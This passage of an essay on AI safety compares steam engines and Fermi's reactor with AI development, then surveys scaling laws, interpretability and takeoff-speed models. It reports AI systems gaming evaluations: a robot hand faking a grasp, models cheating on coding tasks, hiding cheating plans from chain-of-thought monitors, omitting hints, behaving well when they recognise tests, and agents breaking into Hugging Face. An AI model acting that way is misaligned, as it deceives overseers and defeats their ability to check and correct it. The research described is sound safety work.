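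The first half of this argument proves less than it seems to, because a theory of an AI's goals might be useful even if it can't predict the AI's actions. Nobody can predict the moves a chess program will make against a player stronger than its programmers, but people can predict that it will try to win. The second half requires the caretakers to know when to stop feeling comfortable, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that they would. Bieger and colleagues reply that a limited and fallible AI would be unlikely to plan such a turn early on without someone noticing. This is plausible while the AI is still a baby, but the important question is how long that stage lasts.

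Some researchers held views between these two. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed the field's proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and judged AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like architectures to be the most promising in the long term. Although Sotala worked at MIRI, neither of the approaches he and Yampolskiy favored would come with a proof of safety.

### Steam before thermodynamics

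Engineers have often built machines before understanding them, and the steam engine is the usual example. Thomas Newcomen was using an engine to pump water out of a coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the efficiency of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put the laws of thermodynamics into their modern form around 1850. By then steam engines had been in use for well over a century, and people had studied heat partly to explain how they worked.

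However, the engines were not safe. Newcomen's used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure, so earlier experience was a poor guide when Richard Trevithick turned to high pressure around 1800. In 1803 one of his boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed several men. He responded by fitting a second safety valve that the operator could not adjust. Boilers went on exploding for the rest of the century. One explosion destroyed the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. Inspection and design standards eventually made such accidents rare.

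Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because each one was local, so other engineers survived to examine the wreck and had time to change the next design. To prevent the deaths, boilermakers needed to know how iron plates, rivets and valves fail. Thermodynamics would not have taught them this, because it deals with the most work an engine can get from its heat. By analogy, a complete theory of intelligence might explain why AI works and still leave out what people need to control it.

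### Fermi's delayed neutrons

The first nuclear reactor is a better example for those who think understanding should come first. Enrico Fermi's team built it from graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that may split other nuclei. The key quantity is the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

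*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the figures for the reactor's first run. Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006, and the radioactivity then doubled every two minutes. When he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, it had doubled 14 times, an increase of about 16,000 times.

The slow doubling depended on a fact about fission. Nearly all the neutrons appear at once, but about 0.65 per cent of them come from fragments that take seconds or minutes to decay. Lecture notes from WTAMU, a university in Texas, show what would happen without these delayed neutrons. The number of neutrons after a time *t* is

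*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^((*k* − 1)*t*/*τ*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *τ* is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next, about a thousandth of a second in a reactor of this type. With *k* = 1.0006, the doubling time is 0.693 × 0.001 / 0.0006, or about 1.2 seconds. The rise that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken 16 seconds.

The delayed neutrons change this by lengthening the average generation. They are only 0.65 per cent of the total, but they arrive about 13 seconds late on average, which adds about 0.085 seconds to the average generation. The same formula then gives a doubling time of about 100 seconds. This calculation is rough, because it treats all the neutrons as sharing one average delay, but the result is close to the two minutes reported.

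The safety margin ended at a *k* of about 1.0065, where the reaction could sustain itself on the prompt neutrons alone and the delayed ones would no longer slow it down. In WTAMU's example, with *k* = 1.01, the number of neutrons grows 22,000-fold in one second. Fermi knew this limit and raised *k* less than a tenth of the way from 1 to it.

Fermi relied on experiment as well as theory. Physicists discovered delayed neutrons by experiment in 1939, and Fermi's group built about thirty smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction, before the one in Chicago. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes measurements made during construction and compares the expected critical size with the observed one. Nobody in 1942 had a complete theory of the nucleus, but Fermi's group had an equation for the growth of the reaction, measured values for the quantities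 in it, and good grounds for believing that measurements made below the threshold would still hold just above it.

### Which precedent fits a process that speeds itself up?

An intelligence explosion would resemble the reactor more than a steam engine in the most important respect, because the output of each round feeds the next. The time people have to correct a compounding process depends on its growth rate, so it is useful to know that rate before starting. Training runs and chip shortages could keep AI research slow enough for people to follow, much as delayed neutrons did for the reactor, but a change that removed those delays could make it far faster without warning.

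But researchers have no agreed equivalent of *k* for AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky suggested a crude one, a counter of the improvements a program makes to itself. If a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day made 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter would trigger a shutdown and page the programmers. He pointed out that this would miss a takeoff in which the improvements became better but not more numerous, and one that was over within the first 50,000. Fermi could rely on a count because neutrons, unlike improvements to a program, are all alike.

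The reactor differs from AI in other ways, most of them discouraging. AI systems that do research are meant to improve the process of developing AI, whereas neutrons do not alter the design of the pile to raise *k*. A sufficiently capable AI might also recognise that it is being measured and behave differently, which a pile of graphite cannot do. Finally, nobody can be sure that a method of controlling a weak AI will work on a strong one, while cadmium absorbs neutrons in the same way however many there are.

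The comparison may also be too pessimistic. AI improvement might slow to a stop on its own, and people can examine a halted program in more detail than an exploded boiler. If AI systems improve gradually and their failures stay local, the history of steam, including its casualties, becomes relevant again. So the choice of precedent depends largely on how fast the takeoff is, which Yudkowsky debated with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and on whether failures can be contained.

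Trevithick and Fermi both moved from familiar conditions into new ones. Trevithick learned what would change only when his boiler burst, whereas Fermi knew beforehand.

### Deep learning arrives without a theory

While this dispute went on, other people built increasingly capable systems. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. No theory had predicted how well such networks would work. At a machine learning conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy and called for more understanding. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered that useful devices, such as the steam engine, have nearly always preceded their theory.

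This favoured the experimenters' view of how AI would develop, but the systems did not resemble the ones they had planned to study. Bieger and colleagues had imagined an AI that would start out like a baby, with little knowledge, and learn what its caretakers chose to teach it. They had warned that an AI that could read and use the internet might acquire vast amounts of knowledge, and they had wanted to prevent this to avoid a fast takeoff. Developers of language models do nearly the opposite. They first train a model on text from the internet and only then teach it how to behave, so the model may learn a great deal about people before anyone tries to shape its aims.

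In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought people might build AGI with methods much like the existing ones, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and proposed to work on aligning it directly. The work would apply if people did build AGI this way, and researchers could start at once and test their ideas on real systems. If aligning such systems turned out to be impossible, developers would have a concrete reason to agree not to build them.

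Goertzel had said that people would pass on their values better through interaction than by definition. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that interaction could work for a very simple preference. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A network learned to predict these choices, and the researchers trained the robot to do what the network predicted the person would like. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down what a backflip was.

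In the same project, a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It learned this because the person judging it rewarded what looked right. The method can replace a written theory of what people want, but only where people can judge the result.

MIRI adjusted to deep learning more slowly. In 2016 it added a second agenda, on aligning machine learning systems, and in 2018 Soares announced new lines of research whose results the institute would keep private by default. He said the aim was to become less confused about the problem. By the end of 2020 this work had produced much less than MIRI's leaders had hoped, and they were looking for other approaches. In 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would put policy and public communication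 first.

Yudkowsky and Soares also regret some of MIRI's influence on the people who built AI before having a theory of intelligence. At a conference it organised, MIRI introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of what became Google DeepMind, to their first major funder.

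## How well are today's AI systems understood?

Researchers have no theory of intelligence, but they can now stop a language model mid-calculation, read every number inside it, change some of them and run it again. They have learned a good deal this way, but can explain only fragments of what happens inside a model. They can usually train a model to behave as they want, but the exceptions keep surprising them. Conitzer recalls several new safety failures in leading models over the last two years and is not sure that his field clearly anticipated them.

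### What a scaling law predicts

The scaling laws developers use before a training run mostly concern the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

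In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because text is partly unpredictable. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about a hundred times as much computing and lower the loss to about 1.81. OpenAI used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

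Nobody can tell from a drop of that size what the larger model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an ability that matters for only a few tokens hardly affects it. Many useful tasks also require many correct steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step task rises from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of finishing the task rises from 12 to 82 per cent, and a smooth improvement looks like a sudden new ability. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 had this limitation. Earlier models had got worse as they grew on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

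The formula also leaves out post-training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They think nobody can say definitively whether capabilities will grow exponentially with it, linearly, or somewhere in between. To extrapolate, they recommend "benchmark stitching", which puts the results of many tests on one scale so that the trend does not end when models master a particular test. This improves forecasts of the general level of capability, but it does not show which abilities will arrive together.

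### When the yardstick runs out

METR measures how long a task AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people need. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

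METR can estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, only if the model fails enough of its tasks, and METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the method in March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

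The ceiling is a limit of the test, and the models' abilities may be well above it. METR could raise it by writing longer tasks, but someone would have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a person. Even a good measurement would apply only to self-contained tasks with a clear score, and a 50% success rate on those tasks still means failing half the time. Forecasting is still the best developed kind of understanding, but by mid-2026 METR could no longer measure the best existing model's capability on its own scale.

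### Tracing one answer

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is the best-known statement of why interpretability matters and how far it had to go. Amodei wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers do not understand their own creations. He compared questioning a model suspected of deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before its release.

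Amodei said he would bet strongly on having such a scan within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan might come three to nine years after the systems it is most needed for. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

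The main technical obstacle is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described how their team at Anthropic gets around it:

1. They train a second network to imitate the layers of neurons that process each token. It consists of millions of units called features, and training penalises it for using many at once. Only about a hundred are active at any token, and a single feature often corresponds to something people recognise, such as Texas.
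2. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back whatever the imitation got wrong as unexplained "error" terms. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrected imitation now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. With those parts fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The researchers can therefore draw a graph of the steps from prompt to answer.
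4. Such a graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because two networks can give the same answer for different reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with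 California features, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it used the intermediate step.

The method accounts for much less of a model's behaviour than this example suggests. Ameisen and colleagues tested an imitation of a small 18-layer research model without its corrections. After they excluded the easy prompts, it chose the same next token as the original on half of those that remained. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

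These prompts were only a line or two long. An AI agent that works on a codebase for a day produces far more text than anyone could trace this way, and an important decision may depend on something it read hours earlier.

### Settling for less than a full explanation

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team was disappointed by progress in this work, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method related to step 1 above. It expected a detector built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The approximation error also showed no sign of disappearing. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Robert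 Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarized his view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Nanda's team argued that researchers can do useful safety work without fully explaining how a model works, and gave an example from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

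This was a success, since without it Anthropic might have accepted the rate of zero. But the 8 per cent is hard to interpret. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher. The intervention might also have disturbed something else and produced bad behaviour that would not otherwise occur. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. Nanda's team claims that the ambitious approach is one bet among several, not that it is impossible.

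In July 2026 a group at Anthropic published another partial method, which takes much less compute to run, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The method looks for the part of a model's internal activity that the model could put into words. Each layer of a model passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change to *h* at one layer alters *h* at the last layer (∂*h*(last)/∂*h*(layer)), for the current token and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. They can use this average to turn the activity at a layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

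For example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence correctly while the list showed "nine" and then "seven". In another test, they asked it to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it said rugby.

These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on its answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's internal representations of various concepts into the part that their method reads and the rest. When they swapped one concept for another using the readable part, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the rest.

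However, routine processing mostly happens outside these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as a model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the patterns entirely, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

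The most striking results for safety came from models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a flaw. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When someone asked it for a program to check credit card numbers, the list at the start of its answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", though nothing in the request suggested deceit. A normal model's list contained only ordinary words such as "code" and "request". But the researchers already knew the flaw and were counting words from a list of terms for deception. They do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be sufficient. A bad habit might become so automatic that it bypasses them, and a plan might depend on a concept that has no one-word name.

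Nanda repeated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, as he reports in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He expects the tool to help auditors think of hypotheses, but also to raise many false alarms. He does not think it will reliably flag everything important, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He adds that hardly any existing interpretability technique meets a higher standard than this. Anthropic's goal of reliable detection by 2027 requires a technique that meets a higher standard.

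### Training teaches more than the task

Researchers know less about how training shapes a model's aims than about how it lowers the loss. Jan Betley and colleagues found a clear example by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that showed only an assistant answering a request for code with code that contained a security flaw, without telling the user. On a selection of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave none.

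The team also trained a model on similar code, but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the kind of assistant that would write them.

Something similar can happen in training that is closer to what companies do. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced the cheating model in the credit card example by training it on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then letting it practise on the company's real training tasks. As Gurnee and colleagues recount, it learned to cheat on a large fraction of them and then misbehaved in other ways that nobody had trained it to. Further safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it remained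 misaligned when working as a programming agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

Within months of Betley's paper, a team at OpenAI found internal features in the misaligned models that corresponded to a "toxic" character, and showed that a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore good behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the misbehaviour mostly did not spread if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Both results fit the idea that a model learns what sort of character it is from what it practises. This knowledge is useful, but researchers gained it only after the misbehaviour had surprised them. Developers still cannot tell from a new set of training data what character a model will learn.

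### Behaving well for the examiner

Developers usually judge a model's aims by testing its behaviour, but tests become less informative once the model can recognise them. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information from users. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

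But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. During an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions because they believed someone was testing them. Part of the improvement to 0.4 per cent may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, but the researchers could not say how much.

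They could study the problem only because the models' suspicions appeared in their written reasoning. This chain of thought is the most useful source of information that overseers have about a reasoning model, since anyone can read it, but it can mislead them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Their graph showed that it had estimated the approximate sum and worked out the last digit separately. Claude gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also leave things out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

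Developers can also make a model's reasoning less honest by trying to improve it. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Many researchers have since advised companies not to penalise models directly for what they write in their chain of thought. Following this advice may not be enough to keep the reasoning readable, because it can become harder to follow for other reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

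### The case for thinking that understanding is adequate

Training works better than a list of its failures suggests. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, which mostly do what their users ask and decline most of what their developers told them to decline. Language models routinely understand ordinary human requests, which many writers twenty years ago expected to be among the hardest parts of the problem. Serious misbehaviour is a small share of what the models do, although it has happened outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

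Researchers have also begun to use knowledge of a model's internals to find new ways to train it. Gurnee and colleagues predicted from their account of how models reason that training a model to respond differently when interrupted would also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They added a question asking the model to reflect to unfinished tasks, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with relevant ethical principles. As predicted, the model's behaviour changed even when they tested it without the question. On a test of whether a model admits that an earlier bug report was fabricated, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the internal patterns that the training had added raised the score to 0.22. On another test, of resistance to instructions to deceive, removing the patterns undid only part of the gain, so their explanation is incomplete.

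Some theorists believe a broader science is taking shape. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues point to several kinds of evidence, including simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and regularities such as the scaling laws. Engineers already use some of this theory. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how to choose training settings on a small model that would also be right for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion.

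Fermi had similar advance knowledge, but of a different quantity. Engineers can use Yang's theory to train a larger network efficiently, but not to predict what the network will do in situations unlike its training, which is where the dangerous surprises have come from. An optimist can answer that car makers also lack a theory of everything a car might do, and rely on long experience with similar cars. That is a good answer for present models, as long as next year's are similar to them.

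### What would carry over to much stronger models

Some of this knowledge would probably still hold after a large increase in capability. Scaling laws have held across models that differ enormously in size, so a somewhat larger model of the same design should fit them too. If an AI system invented a new design, researchers would have to measure the constants again and check that the formula still applied. Work on emergent misalignment has shown that training a model on one thing can change its behaviour elsewhere. That also seems likely to remain true, since it does not depend on the model being weak, but it does not tell developers what will change.

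Interpretability methods transfer from one model to the next better than particular findings do. Features extracted from one model do not describe the next, and researchers have to train a new imitation of each model to trace its computations, which is expensive. The lists of words are easier to produce for a new model. Nanda found that ten short prompts seemed to be enough to set up the method, and he thinks this would be feasible even for the largest models. It is uncertain whether the lists would be as meaningful for those models, because Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the patterns they found change with a model's size.

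One of their experiments gives a reason for concern. When they told models to think about something while copying a text, the larger models tended to do so more successfully. When they told models to ignore something, it still sometimes appeared in the lists. This imperfect control helps overseers, because a model that cannot keep a thought out of its readable activity cannot easily hide it from them. Nobody has shown that stronger models will learn to keep thoughts out of that activity, but it would be natural for them to gain more control over their own processing, and the researchers did not set out to test how far that control could go.

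Behavioural tests are the most likely to lose their value, since a more capable model should be better at telling a test from real use. Anthropic's auditors knew there was a problem with their tests of Sonnet 4.5 partly because the model sometimes said it suspected a test. If it had recognised the tests just as well without saying so, the auditors would have seen the same score of 0 per cent, with much less reason to doubt it.

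## How much time would a rapid transition leave for learning?

Researchers learned much of what they know about language models only after something had gone wrong. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and OpenAI published its account of the features behind it four months later, in June. That is quick for scientific research, but a fast takeoff might produce several generations of AI in that time.

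### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about takeoff for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected it to be fast, taking weeks or hours instead of years or decades, and local, with one project leaving the rest of the world behind. His main evidence came from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet a modest change in design made an enormous difference to what humans can do. He also argued that human intelligence played no part in redesigning the brain as it evolved, whereas an AI could use its intelligence to rewrite its own code.

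Hanson started from economic history. The world economy had doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting, every thousand years or so under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. If another transition followed the same pattern, he thought, the economy might double every month or even every week. He expected any such transition to be fast but broad, because most innovation consists of many small improvements from many places, and rivals copy or buy them. He saw no reason for a single team to outgrow everyone else combined.

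Hanson thinks a faulty machine would be one among many, and its competitors, customers and insurers would have reason to notice the fault. In that case, people could learn from failures even in a fast transition, though they might struggle to keep up. Yudkowsky thinks one system would pull ahead, and everything that matters would have to be right before it did, because nobody outside the project would be strong enough to correct it afterwards.

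Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Leading AI systems have come from a few very rich companies, and competitors have often caught up within months. The systems also needed a vast amount of human text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge over clever design. But one general method has worked in many fields with little hand-built expertise, as Yudkowsky expected. The present spread of ability among companies may also not last, because, as Ord points out, recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A transition that began with closely matched companies, as Hanson imagined, could therefore end with one far ahead, as Yudkowsky imagined.

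### A feedback loop on fixed chips

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly from analogies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson later tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They imagined AI that can do all the work of AI research, and asked what would happen if the stock of chips then stopped growing.

Let *S* be software performance, here the amount of research that AI can do in a month on those chips. Let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

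1. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
2. AI now does the research, and *S* has just doubled, so research goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1, the doublings all take the same time and growth is exponential. The doublings get longer if *r* is below 1 and shorter if it is above 1. The table shows how much *r* matters if the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

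| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the last five of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 6 weeks |

In this idealised model, infinitely many doublings would take about 27 months at *r* = 1.2 and about 10 months at *r* = 2. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, so the model must break down before then. The last column matters most for learning. At *r* = 2, people would have more than eight months to study the first 32-fold improvement and six weeks for the next.

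### How good are the estimates of *r*?

When software performance and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software performance divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software had been doubling in efficiency about every six months. They concluded that this was probably faster than the growth in the number of researchers, which would put *r* above 1. Later in 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

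The range covers nearly everything from a loop that soon stops to one too fast for anyone to follow, and the data do little to narrow it. The six-month figure is midway between two estimates. The first is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The second is that the price of running a model had halved about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. If research effort doubled once a year, a software doubling time of 5 months would give *r* = 2.4, and one of 14 months would give *r* = 0.86.

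Other fields give mixed evidence. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. *r* can be high even when new ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that sustaining the doubling of transistor density on chips took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. But density had doubled about 21 times over that period and research effort only about four times, which implies an *r* of about 5.

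The estimates for AI may also be biased. Researchers had more and more chips for their experiments over the same years, so counting only researchers may credit them with progress that came from the extra chips. The value of *r* may also fall as the best ideas run out. In the other direction, measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have contributed more to progress than efficiency did. The estimates make an explosion plausible, but they are too imprecise for planning a safety programme around a particular number of months.

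### No faster than its generations

The model also assumes that every improvement in software speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody first has to train, test and deploy the next system. Ord shows that this delay, called the generation time, changes what kind of growth is possible.

If every round of the loop takes three months, there are four rounds in a year, and four finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. Growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite on a particular date, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, which requires the time per round to approach zero. For example, if the first round took three months and each later round took half as long as the one before, all the rounds would fit into six months, and even improvements of a constant size would add up without limit.

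Progress could still be fast. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote, such as *A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(e^*t*), where *A* is capability and *t* is time. If *A* starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. He expects any such growth to end when the generation time cannot get any shorter. He thinks the models he criticises may understate what could happen before that limit, because they measure efficiency, which amounts to the quantity of AI labour, and leave out any increase in intelligence.

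In the table's fastest case, the tenth doubling takes four days. If every doubling required a new generation of AI systems and each generation took at least a month, the ten doublings would take almost 14 months instead of 10. But a single generation might contain several doublings. Overseers would then have more time between systems but a bigger jump to understand each time, so the extra weeks might not make their task easier.

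The main reason to expect each generation of AI to take a long time is that training runs last for months. Forethought replies that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten a run instead of training a larger model. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, don't require a new run. Release dates are only a rough guide to generation time, but the gaps between releases have been short. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6 arrived less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos about two months after that.

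Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes something close to the multiplication factor *k* that Fermi used. He calls it a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for the number of people each patient infects:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger ones in later cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect dies away if *R* is below 1.

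In Burtsev's model, the delay *τ* between an improvement and its return as better research limits how fast AI gains can grow, roughly as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Additional researchers or chips can raise the growth rate only to ln *R*/*τ*. With *R* = 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain could double no faster than about every ten months, while a delay of two months would allow doubling about every three and a half months. The limit applies to small gains near the current path of progress, so it does not forecast the whole transition.

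Human review restrains the loop by lengthening *τ*, and may also do so by lowering *χ*. It is also one way people learn what their systems are doing. A company that automates review to save time would therefore shorten the time available for learning and lose one way to learn.

### Is the loop already speeding up?

Burtsev warns that fast progress does not show that *R* is above 1, because more money or more chips can also speed up progress. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may also look like ordinary progress for some time. Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related threshold from economic elasticities and judged in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

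The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October. The team examined scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main conclusions. METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

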